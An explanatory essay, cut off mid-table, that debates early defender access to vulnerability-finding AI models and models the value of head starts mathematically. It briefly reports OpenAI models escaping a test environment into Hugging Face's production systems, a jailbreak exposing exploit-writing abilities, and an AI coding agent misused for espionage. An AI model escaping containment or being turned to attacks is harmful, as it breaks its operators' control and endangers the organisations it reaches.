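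IAPS supports early access but thinks companies left to themselves will give too little of it to the defenders who most need help. Open-source software is part of millions of products, yet its maintainers often have little money to search for flaws or reward people who report them. An independent researcher has little reason to spend thousands of dollars searching and then give the results to a project that pays nothing, particularly when criminals, brokers and governments will pay for a serious flaw. IAPS therefore wants the US government to fund both searches and repairs, and suggests copying a German programme that pays the researchers who find flaws and the maintainers who fix them.

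An older argument supports paying for better tools as well as for individual flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, which covers work by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, argues that new bug-hunting tools reduce attackers' supply of secret flaws much faster than bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) do. A bounty usually removes one flaw, while a tool can keep finding more.

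IAPS also wanted an access programme for operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment in power stations, water plants and factories. The first announced members of Project Glasswing did not include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make many of these systems, although any of them could have been among the unnamed members. Anthropic partly addressed this concern in June, when it expanded the project into power and water.

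IAPS also wants the government to enforce export controls on computing hardware and help AI companies protect their models from theft. These measures could lengthen the defenders' lead by delaying adversaries who would otherwise train or steal an equally capable model. But IAPS also thinks a surge in discovered vulnerabilities could overwhelm the organisations that have to install patches. Many hospitals and public utilities can't easily take their systems offline, so IAPS asks for more money for remediation alongside wider access.

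### Schneier's conditional agreement

The security writer Bruce Schneier responded to Holley in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). "They're right," he wrote, adding that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and "push those patches out to users quickly". His reason, given in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, is that an installed patch permanently stops attackers from using the flaw, whereas an exploit works only until defenders fix the flaw.

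In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defenders to benefit most where flaws are easy to confirm and patch, which includes phones, web browsers and large internet services. Factory equipment and household devices such as fridges are much harder to update, and some can't be updated at all. In large cloud systems, thousands of services interact, so a model may report a flaw that engineers can't reproduce reliably enough to be sure it is real.

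Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to win "eventually, probably", possibly after a few years of constant hacks. For machines that nobody can patch, they recommend firewalls that restrict what can reach them. Learning about the flaws in those machines early can still help their owners decide what to block, but it doesn't remove the flaws.

Schneier is also less sure that AI will fix flaws as well as it finds them, because a fix must work with the rest of the program and people have to test it more broadly. In his May 2026 essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he wrote that finding and exploiting flaws seemed easier than finding and fixing them. If that remains true, giving both sides the same model would help attackers more at first, and defenders would need the extra time.

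He agrees about the technology but doesn't think an AI company should decide alone who gets it. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on his blog, argues that a for-profit company should not make such decisions for a democratic society, however good its intentions. Someone who holds this view can support letting defenders go first while wanting a public body to choose them.

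## The case for wider access, and the case that early access achieves little

Schneier accepts that defenders should go first but objects to a company choosing them. Two other groups of critics go further. One wants the models opened to almost every defender at once, because any selected group will leave out most of the people who do defensive work. The other doubts that a head start is worth much to anyone, since models already on sale find many of the same flaws and users install fixes slowly. Some people hold both views, although the two are in tension, because people without the restricted models haven't lost much if those models add little.

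### Defenders outside the chosen group

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that defenders were already doing badly. When companies he worked for had testers try to break in, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. He thinks a new supply of unknown flaws gives real attackers little, because they could already get in more or less when they chose. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, he says, cheap AI searches would have caused an obvious surge in break-ins by now, and he sees none.

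Defenders are short of labour, which the models could supply. Saxe imagines a hundred agents working for each human engineer, finding flaws, correcting badly configured systems and eventually making repairs on their own. Someone must first build reliable tools around the models, and he expects this to take many company engineers, open-source enthusiasts and academics, much as graduate students and professors did the early work on fuzzing. He adds that people once feared Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, for the same reasons they now fear these models, and that the argument for giving defenders access to it proved correct. He would support withholding a model if the evidence favoured it.

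Saxe's evidence on attackers is thin. Google's analysts counted more exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025, though they were not counting break-ins. If attackers rarely need new flaws, defenders gain less by removing them, so his case depends heavily on the other work that agents could do. Supporters of early access also reply that equal tools help attackers at first, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and that attackers adopt new tools faster. If they are right, giving everyone the AI on the same day would immediately start the worst period for defenders.

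Open-source maintainers have a more practical complaint. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in more than twenty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. In spring 2026 Alpha-Omega offered him access to Mythos Preview. He signed the contract, waited for weeks, and eventually agreed to let someone else run the model on curl and send him a report. He didn't much mind, because he had little time to experiment with the model.

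Supporters answer, in the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, that the programme exists to help people like Stenberg. Only organisations with large budgets used to be able to afford advanced security tools, and the foundation wants maintainers to have them too. By autumn Anthropic was also running OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects on Anthropic's machines and sends the maintainers the results. Curl joined at the end of October. Maintainers can benefit from such a service without having access to the model, but it doesn't help outside researchers who want to search other people's code.

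Curl's experience suggests that those researchers matter. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described a scan that led to five confirmed vulnerabilities, and the earlier Mythos scan had led to one. By about November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, so at least 75 came from other people and tools. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the same flaws if curl had not asked for the November scan. But few projects attract as many volunteers as curl, and an obscure library may have nobody looking at it.

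Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, restrictions on Anthropic's model stopped Hugging Face's investigators from using it to analyse the intruder's logs. They turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so the stolen passwords in the logs never went to an outside company.

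Mani Sundaram, writing for the internet company Akamai, used the incident to argue that defenders need open models. More than 50 companies and other organisations had formed an alliance for the same cause. Three months before the break-in, Hugging Face had made a broader argument in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It attributed the results of Mythos Preview to the whole system, including the computing power and the software around the model, and expected that smaller models used by security experts could do similar work more cheaply. It also argued that an organisation can inspect an open system instead of trusting a vendor's description of it. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it did have trouble with the logs.

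Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers incident response, but even a two-day wait for approval is slow during a break-in, so a company has to apply before it needs help.

### Countries that depend on American permission

Europe's banks were among the defenders without access in April, when only some American banks had Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, urged European governments to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for access, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). The Bundesbank argued that without the model, European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had it, The Next Web reported.

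Theurer's superior, Joachim Nagel, had made a commercial argument the week before. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that he wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions". A bank with a better tool for securing its systems has an advantage over its rivals, and a private American company had decided which banks got that tool.

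Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing on Mythos on 6 May, citing short notice. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called its absence "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Elderson of the European Central Bank, however, acknowledged that euro area banks had no access to the model but told them that "Lack of access is no excuse for inertia", according to Startmag.

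Anthropic addressed part of this complaint in June by expanding access to include organisations from more than 15 countries. It also promised Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Then, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those working in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

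The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that exposed the model's ability to find flaws and write exploits. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had alerted the government, according to Mike Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. Supporters of restricted access can also cite this episode, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier, and only its safeguards kept ordinary users from using the abilities of the restricted version.

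The order hardly affected some of the first Glasswing members. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA had none. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available abroad again. ENISA had to wait until September for access, and by then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which remained closed to the agency, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

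Two researchers at the University of Surrey built a general argument on these events. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, reason that:

1. The best models are becoming part of how a country defends its networks.
2. The United States and China produce those models, and either can withdraw access within days.
3. Attackers keep models nearly as good, because they can run open-weight ones or misuse ordinary commercial accounts.
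4. So a country can lose the tool for its own defence while still facing attackers who have something close to it.

They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to other countries in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But most countries cannot build their own rival to Claude. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

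Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that, as a fallback, important organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and keep a copy of an open-weight model in their own country with enough hardware to run it. This would be a weaker defence, because in July tests the best open-weight model was still well behind the closed ones at writing exploits. It may also be unreliable, because the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that month. A coalition of technology companies replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, all Glasswing partners, signed that statement, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

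The two researchers concede that the danger lies mostly in the future. Poor basic security still explains most successful intrusions, and they think spending on basic security almost certainly protects a poorer country better today than spending on training a model. They also generalise from a single episode, in which the public model was back within three weeks. They don't oppose early access itself, and they ask developers to create schemes that keep allied security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders connected even when governments restrict everyone else.

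That request goes beyond Schneier's wish for a public body to choose the recipients. The U.S. Commerce Department did intervene in June, but it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. It also answers only to American voters, so a French hospital had as little say in its decision as in Anthropic's.

### How much of the launch was publicity

Critics who doubt the value of a head start often begin by questioning the motives behind the launch. Six days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called it "very much a PR play" that had worked, because reporters were repeating the company's claims without examining them. He suspected that OpenAI then described its own model as equally frightening to win back some attention. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a financial motive, because AI companies depend on investors'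 confidence and warning that a new model is dangerous also advertises its power.

More importantly, Schneier observed that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. If such results hold up, keeping Mythos Preview from attackers delays them less than the announcement implied.

Stenberg reached a similar conclusion from the scan of curl. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had.

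But those earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg points out that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. His result could mean that Mythos Preview was hardly better than its rivals, or that curl had fewer bugs left for any tool to find. He also stresses that all modern AI models are much better at finding bugs than traditional analysers, and that projects that have never used one will probably find a huge number of flaws.

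Anthropic's main reply to the charge that the launch was for publicity is that Mythos Preview built exploits far more often than the older model did in the Firefox experiment. A scan like curl's doesn't measure that ability. Schneier agrees that the new models are better at building attacks, and says that people who are panicking are right about the problem, even if nobody can predict the date. Masnick places the launch between marketing hype and proper caution, and reports that people in the industry find the model useful but "not magical". A company can exaggerate a product and still be right to release it carefully, so the motive for the launch is weak evidence about whether the head start works.

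In the same April post, Schneier wrote that defenders had a temporary advantage because they could start fixing a flaw as soon as they found it, while attackers also had to build an exploit. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public. He later remarked that finding and fixing flaws seems harder than finding and exploiting them, and many of the sceptics think defenders lose their head start at the fixing stage.

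### Finding flaws was not the slow part

*Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, which the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis (2026) published the day after the launch, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because its software depends on something older than the iPhone. Meanwhile, an attacker can have an AI system write exploits for publicly known flaws, test them and send them to tens of thousands of targets over lunch. The attacker doesn't need a change-review committee's approval or money from next year's budget. The airport computer's owners already have more known flaws than they can deal with, so a list of new ones would not help them.

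Attacks carried out with AI so far support Ellis. In a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, Anthropic's own coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, using mostly simple, open-source tools. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen up to mid-2026 relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Defenders with early access to a model could have found many new flaws without stopping any of these campaigns.

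Checking a long list of reported flaws is a burden even for a well-run project. OSS-Scanner's first email to curl, on 5 November, reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers spent days on them and agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report was wrong in a way that made its suggested patch dangerous, since the patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Some of the other suggested patches were almost right, but most repairs took human effort, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Most maintainers have less help than he does, and Anthropic's own figures already show far more candidate flaws than people have checked.

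Programmers add new flaws while maintainers work through old ones. Hugging Face warns that companies that reward engineers for the number of features they ship, rather than for the quality of their code, may produce vulnerabilities faster by using AI. Woodward and Rogoyski add that people with little programming experience now create software by describing it to a model, and that some of this software ends up in companies' everyday systems. If new flaws appear fast enough, there will be as many flaws at the end of the access window as at the beginning.

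Supporters reasonably reply that slow repairs are a reason to start early. If a hospital supplier needs six months to fix a flaw and distribute the patch, it needs to learn of the flaw six months before attackers do. This argument works only if the lead is that long. With a two-month lead, the supplier would still be working on the patch when attackers got the tool, though it would be further along than if it had started when they did. Supporters answer the complaint about new code by saying that the same models can check each change before it ships, as Mozilla plans to do. Curl already uses AI reviewers this way, and Stenberg says they help but some bugs still get through.

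### Disclosures that show attackers where to look

A successful search for flaws also creates secrets that many people must keep. *PHP2Shell* (Katie Moussouris, 2026) recounts how one such secret got out in October 2026. Researchers had found flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. The research firm Calif reported the first one on 11 August under an OpenAI programme, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, and in September it sent further ways to attack it.

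One of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. That was enough for a team at Chainguard, which distributes secured software, to find the same bugs that night with a leading AI model, according to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, and PHP announced that it was bringing its release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack. Chainguard then shipped the fix more than six hours before the agreed time.

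Moussouris compares this with 2008, when Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Kaminsky asked fellow researchers not to speculate in public, and the patches did not make the flaw obvious. It still stayed secret for only 13 days after the patches came out. Moussouris thinks the research community is now too large for such requests to work, and that skilled people can work out a flaw from a hint.

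She is writing about disclosure in general, not Glasswing, but the risk grows with the number of reports a programme sends out. Anyone who hears about a report learns that a particular program has a flaw worth looking for, and could use a public model to search the same code. This is also a problem for the case for wider access, because each additional finder may accidentally reveal something.

Supporters reply that secrecy was already failing because several teams were looking at the same parts of PHP. If the first had kept quiet, users would have waited longer for a fix and remained at risk in the meantime. Curl goes further by posting many of its incoming reports publicly, before anyone has assessed them, so that volunteers can help. This is reasonable for low-severity flaws, but it would be reckless for one like PHP's.

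### The factual questions behind the three views

People who agree about how these models work can still disagree about early access because they expect different answers to four questions. The answers below are simplified, since few critics address all four.

| Question | Let chosen defenders go first | Open access at once | Early access achieves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stock of flaws run down? | Yes, if defenders find most flaws and keep new ones out | Yes, but only with far more people searching | No, new code replaces what defenders fix |
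| Do both sides find the same flaws? | Often enough that early fixes block real attacks | Often, and so do outside researchers | Often, but attackers can use public models to find them |
| How long is the lead? | Months, which is long enough to matter | Too short to justify leaving defenders out | Close to nothing for finding flaws, perhaps longer for exploiting them |
| Do fixes arrive in time? | Yes for browsers and large online services, less often elsewhere | More often if every defender has the tools | Mostly not, because installation is slow |

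## A worked model of a head start on a shared stock of flaws

The worked example below uses simple arithmetic to show how much the value of a head start depends on each of those four answers. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

The formulas for white hat and black hat discovery take for granted that somebody finds the flaw. Rescorla also considered a researcher who has just found one and must decide whether to report it, when nobody else may ever find it. Reporting leads to a public fix and costs users *C*pub, the damage from public attacks. Keeping quiet costs them nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, and then it costs *C*priv, the damage from secret use, plus *C*pub. Let *p* be the chance of that rediscovery. Disclosing the flaw lowers the expected harm only if:

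*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

*p* must be above 50% if secret and public attacks do equal damage, and above 90% if public attacks do nine times as much. Rescorla suspected that *p* was tiny, because his data showed little sign that searching used up the flaws. He allowed for one exception, a vendor that can fix a flaw without revealing it. That is hardly possible with open-source code, and attackers may work out the flaw from the changed program anyway.

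Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as AI models improve, which means *p* is rising. Disclosure is therefore easier to justify for a flaw that a Mythos-class model found than for the flaws Rescorla studied, provided that attackers eventually get such a model.

### How searching uses up the flaws

To estimate *p*, one needs to know how fast people find flaws. The usual starting point is the Goel-Okumoto model of 1979, which engineers devised to predict how software becomes more reliable as they test it. It assumes that every undiscovered flaw has the same chance of turning up in any given month. If a program starts with *N* flaws and searchers find each one at a rate *b*, then after *t* months:

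discovery rate = *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*)

The number of flaws left is *N* × e^(−*bt*), where e is the constant equal to about 2.718. With 1,000 flaws and a rate of 0.3 a month, searchers begin at a pace of 300 finds a month. As fewer flaws remain, the pace falls to 50 a month after six months and 8 a month after a year.

Two numbers, the initial pace of discovery and how quickly it falls, describe the whole curve. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from such a model that fast testing could uncover most or all of a program's flaws, perhaps before release.

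The model depends on conditions that real software rarely meets. Ozment lists three in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. The software must not change except for repairs, "time" must mean effort spent searching rather than calendar time, and the tests must resemble real use. Ozment adds that a new search technique can cause a sudden burst of discoveries, which the model cannot represent. A Mythos-class model is arguably such a technique. It raises *b* suddenly, and it may find flaws that older tools never would have.

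Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Ross Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* shows that if searchers find the easy ones first, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw is roughly *K*/*t* after a long period of testing, where *t* is the testing done so far and *K* depends on the original quality of the code. Doubling the testing only halves that chance. Between the sixth and twelfth months of the example, the pace of discovery under Goel-Okumoto falls to a sixth of its earlier level, but under Anderson's rule it falls only to half. The simple Goel-Okumoto model therefore underestimates how hard the last flaws are to clear.

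### Six months alone with the tool

Suppose a body of code holds 1,000 flaws. With the new AI model, defenders find each remaining flaw at a rate of 0.3 a month and attackers at 0.1. Suppose, for now, that defenders fix a flaw the moment they find it.

If both sides start on the same day, the chance that attackers reach a particular flaw first is their rate divided by the combined rate, 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so they reach about 250 flaws first. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

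If defenders get a six-month head start during which attackers cannot search at all, about 165 flaws remain at the end (1,000 × e^(−1.8)). Attackers find a quarter of those first, about 41, which is roughly 209 fewer than without the head start. Most of this reduction comes from the early months, with the first month preventing about 65 such finds and the sixth about 14.

Real attackers keep searching with older tools while they wait for the new one. If those tools let them find flaws at a rate of 0.03 a month during the lead, they find about 113 flaws before defenders do, instead of 41, and the lead prevents 137 finds instead of 209. A head start therefore helps most when the new tool is much better than the ones attackers already have.

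*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) came to the same conclusion with a more elaborate model. In it, a defender and an attacker race week by week over up to three flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or build one from the published patch. When both sides moved from the older model GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first, for as long as suited the developer best, brought the frequency back to 0.27.

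That length was 24 weeks, but it is not a forecast. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a delay costs the developer, so they tried a range of values and reported the result for one of them. They also had no direct measurements of how well each AI model performs each step, so they asked GPT-5.1 to estimate this in the role of five different security experts. Their finding that some head start is better than none is more reliable, because it held in 80% to 95% of their trials for each new model.

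### When fixing is slower than finding

The least realistic assumption in the example is that maintainers fix flaws instantly. If they can fix only 50 a month, defenders still find about 835 flaws in six months, but maintainers fix only 300. That leaves 700 flaws open when the lead ends, of which about 165 have not been found and about 535 have been found but not yet fixed.

Better searching does not shorten this queue. If defenders find flaws twice as fast, 700 are still open after six months, but if maintainers fix twice as many, the number falls to 400.

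Once the lead ends, attackers search the 700 open flaws while maintainers go on fixing 50 a month. Attackers reach about 323 of them before they are fixed, nearly eight times as many as when fixes were instant. With no lead, they would have reached about 568. The head start still spares 245 flaws, slightly more than with instant fixes, because every flaw now stays open longer and each month of warning matters more. Supporters of early access are therefore right that slow repairs are a reason to start early. But more repair work would help at least as much. With 100 fixes a month and the same lead, attackers reach only about 80 flaws.

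Landolt and colleagues also found that the success of attacks depended most on how quickly the defender wrote and tested patches. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated 260 connected computer systems in which AI finds flaws eight times as fast as before. Doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems lowered it only to 0.83. The paper's abstract suggests that weakening the connections can work better in networks of this kind, but its results do not support this. Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing what to fix, so serious flaws may wait behind trivial ones.

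Defenders should still put some of their resources into finding flaws. Cosandal and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed budget between finding and fixing, assuming that both cost the same to speed up. The best split makes the rate of finding equal to the fixing capacity left over after dealing with new flaws.

In another of their examples, AI speeds up both sides by the same factor. Patching keeps pace, but the number of attackers drawn to each flaw now grows faster than defenders can find flaws. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attacks. This result assumes that attackers keep attracting more attackers without limit. Cosandal and colleagues also studied a version in which interest fades.

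### New flaws arrive

Return to instant fixes, and let programmers add 40 new flaws a month. About 277 flaws now remain after the six-month lead, instead of 165. The stock stops falling when searchers find flaws as fast as programmers add them:

settled stock = inflow / total finding rate = 40 / 0.4 = 100

Attackers find a quarter of the new flaws first, which gives them ten a month for as long as programmers keep adding flaws at the same rate. Faghani's equation for the stock has the same structure, and the stock falls to zero only if the inflow is zero.

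The stock settles at 100 flaws whether defenders had a lead of six months, two years or none at all. In this version the lead keeps about 241 flaws from attackers, but only once, and attackers get as many from two years of new code. To protect users for longer, defenders have to change the long-run rates. Halving the inflow, perhaps by checking code before release, cuts the number attackers get to five a month. Doubling the defenders' finding rate cuts it to about six.

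Slow repairs and new flaws together are much worse than either alone. If maintainers fix 50 flaws a month and programmers add 40, the total falls by only ten a month, and 940 flaws are still open after six months. If programmers add more than 50 a month, the total grows without limit, however good the search tool is.

### Flaws that only attackers would find

Attackers may look in places that defenders ignore. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 flaws are in such places and nobody adds new flaws. Attackers eventually find all 200, however long the defenders' lead is. With the six-month lead, attackers also find about 33 of the shared flaws first, for a total of about 233, compared with 400 if defenders had no lead.

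Low overlap between the two sides' finds does not settle whether such flaws are common. Threatpost reported Moussouris's figures from a model of the trade in secret flaws, in which attackers and defenders had 9% of bugs in common in young software and 0.8% in mature products. In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, the bug-bounty company HackerOne reported that it had developed such a model with researchers from MIT and Harvard. If only 9% of the 1,000 flaws were within reach of both sides, a six-month lead would spare about 19 flaws instead of 209.

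The same 9% could also arise if each side finds a random 9% of a program's flaws. Only 9% of one side's finds will then match the other's, even though either side could have found any of them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this sparse sampling and predicts that AI will replace it with dense sampling, in which both sides find most of the flaws. Better tools would therefore raise the overlap if it is low because of sparse sampling, but they may not if it is low because the two sides use different methods.

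### Attackers who read the fixes

The example has also treated a fixed flaw as harmless, although a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. We can include this by counting damage instead of flaws, using the original 1,000 flaws with no new ones added. We assume that secret use of a flaw does one unit of damage and that public attacks on it do another. Defenders eventually publish fixes for all 1,000 flaws, so public attacks do 1,000 units of damage with or without the lead. Secret use adds 250 units without the lead and 41 with it. The lead reduces total damage by about a sixth, from 1,250 units to 1,041.

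Users could do better by installing fixes faster. If this halved the damage from public attacks, the total would fall to 750 even with no lead. Rescorla recommended automatic patching for the same reason. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, concluded that using AI to write exploits helps attackers more than using it to write patches helps defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either.

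A head start can also reduce the public damage if users install fixes before attackers get a tool that is good at turning them into exploits. Landolt and colleagues put an attacker's chance of turning a patch into an exploit at 17% a week with Opus 4.6 and 29% with Mythos Preview. An exploit would then take about six weeks on average with Opus 4.6 and three and a half with Mythos Preview. They assumed that all users install a patch within nine weeks, at a steady pace, so roughly 65% of machines would have the fix after the average wait with Opus 4.6, compared with 38% with Mythos Preview.

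Those estimates may be too favorable to defenders. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into a real system in under four hours and went on to compromise at least 440 systems. If attackers can already do this with the tools they have, restricting access to a better tool will not protect users who take weeks to install a patch.

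The damage count also shows when searching does more harm than good, which is Rescorla's condition applied to a whole stock of flaws. If defenders left all 1,000 flaws alone, attackers searching at 0.1 a month would find about 700 within a year and nearly all of them eventually, doing about 2,000 units of damage, so finding and fixing the flaws is clearly better. But if attackers searched at only 0.001 a month, they would find about 58 flaws in five years and do 116 units of damage, while publishing 1,000 fixes would still lead to about 1,000 units.

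### An attacker who needs only one flaw

Reducing the number of flaws attackers know about does not always reduce break-ins, because one flaw may be enough. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) makes this argument with an invented contest over a product the size of Windows 2000. The product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who wants to break into the British Army's computers, has 1,000 hours a year for testing, while Brian, who defends them, has ten million.

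After a year Paddy has found one bug. Anderson wrote that Brian has found 100,000, so there is only a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. By Anderson's own rates, Brian would have found 10,000, and the chance would be 1%. Correcting the error strengthens his point, because the defender has done 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and has still almost certainly missed Paddy's bug.

The worked example follows the same pattern until very late. With no lead, attackers initially find a flaw about every seven hours. After a six-month lead, they find one about every two days, which hardly hinders an attacker who needs only one. The table assumes instant fixes, no new flaws and idle attackers during the lead.

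| Lead | Flaws left when it ends | Flaws attackers reach first | Chance that attackers reach at least one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | Almost 100% |
| 6 months | 165 | 41 | Almost 100% |
| 12 months | 27 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 18 months | 5 | 1 | 68% |
| 24 months | Fewer than 1 | 0.2 | 17% |

Defenders need a lead of nearly 20 months to bring the chance down to a half. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) proved a general result about completely clearing a finite set of weaknesses. They study attacks on AI systems, but the result applies to any finite set, provided that repairs work and later changes do not undo them. At the example's rates, defenders would need about 33 months to be 95% sure that no flaw is left. If new weaknesses keep arriving, defenders may eventually fix each one without ever having all of them fixed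 at the same time.

Adding defenders after the attackers have started is a poor substitute for a lead. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010), in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, calculated the chance that at least one of *a* attackers finds something when each makes one attempt:

chance = 1 − (1 − *n* × *q*)^*a*

Here *n* is the number of flaws and *q* is the chance that one attempt hits a particular flaw. With ten flaws, 50 attackers and a *q* of 0.001, the attackers' chance of success is about 40%. The formula does not include the number of defenders, so recruiting more of them at that point does not change the result. In the fuller model of the race, even an unlimited number of defenders could not raise their chance of winning above a certain limit. However, removing nine of the ten flaws before the attackers begin cuts the attackers' chance to about 5%.

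How much the one-flaw argument weakens the case for a head start depends on what the attacker is after. A criminal who will rob anyone can use any of the 1,000 flaws, but an attacker with a particular target needs a flaw in software that the target runs. Suppose the 1,000 flaws lie in 100 programs, ten in each, and only one of those programs is useful to the attacker. The chance that attackers reach at least one of its flaws before defenders do is 94% with no lead and 34% with the six-month lead. A head start of realistic length could therefore protect a small program well but still leave many ways into an operating system with hundreds of flaws.

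Defenders can also design systems so that one flaw is not enough. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that the one-flaw argument treats defence as only removing flaws. A sandbox, for instance, can force an attacker to chain several flaws. Suppose that half the flaws in the example break an outer layer of protection and half an inner one, and that an attacker needs one of each. With an 18-month lead, this requirement lowers the attackers' chance of success from 68% to about 19%. With a six-month lead, their chance is still almost 100%, because they find about 20 flaws in each layer before defenders do.

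If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, but Anderson thought this changed little. He did suggest two remedies. A new compiler, the program that turns source code into a working application, might remove half the dangerous bugs at once. Designers could also make the part of a system that security depends on small enough to check completely. Both remove flaws that nobody has found yet, so they work even when defenders and attackers would never have found the same ones.

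## Whether the stock of flaws runs down

The worked example assumed that searching uses up a program's flaws. When Holley wrote that the defects in Firefox are finite, he could have meant any of three things:

- Code that nobody changes holds a finite number of flaws.
- A given tool can find only a finite number of flaws in that code.
- The stock falls over time in living software, which programmers keep changing.

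Hardly anyone disputes that unchanged code contains a finite number of flaws, but this doesn't help defenders if there are too many to fix. Any one tool can find only some of them, but a better tool can find more. The stock that matters to users is the one in software still being developed, and it can stay level or rise even while defenders clear the flaws from old code.

Nobody can directly measure the stock of undiscovered flaws, so researchers track how many flaws people report over time and look for a decline.

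### Rescorla's four operating systems

In 2004 Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by the American standards agency NIST. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the oldest version known to contain it. He then chose one release of each of four operating systems and counted the flaws found in each release every quarter.

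| Release | Date | Flaws | Change in finds per quarter | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
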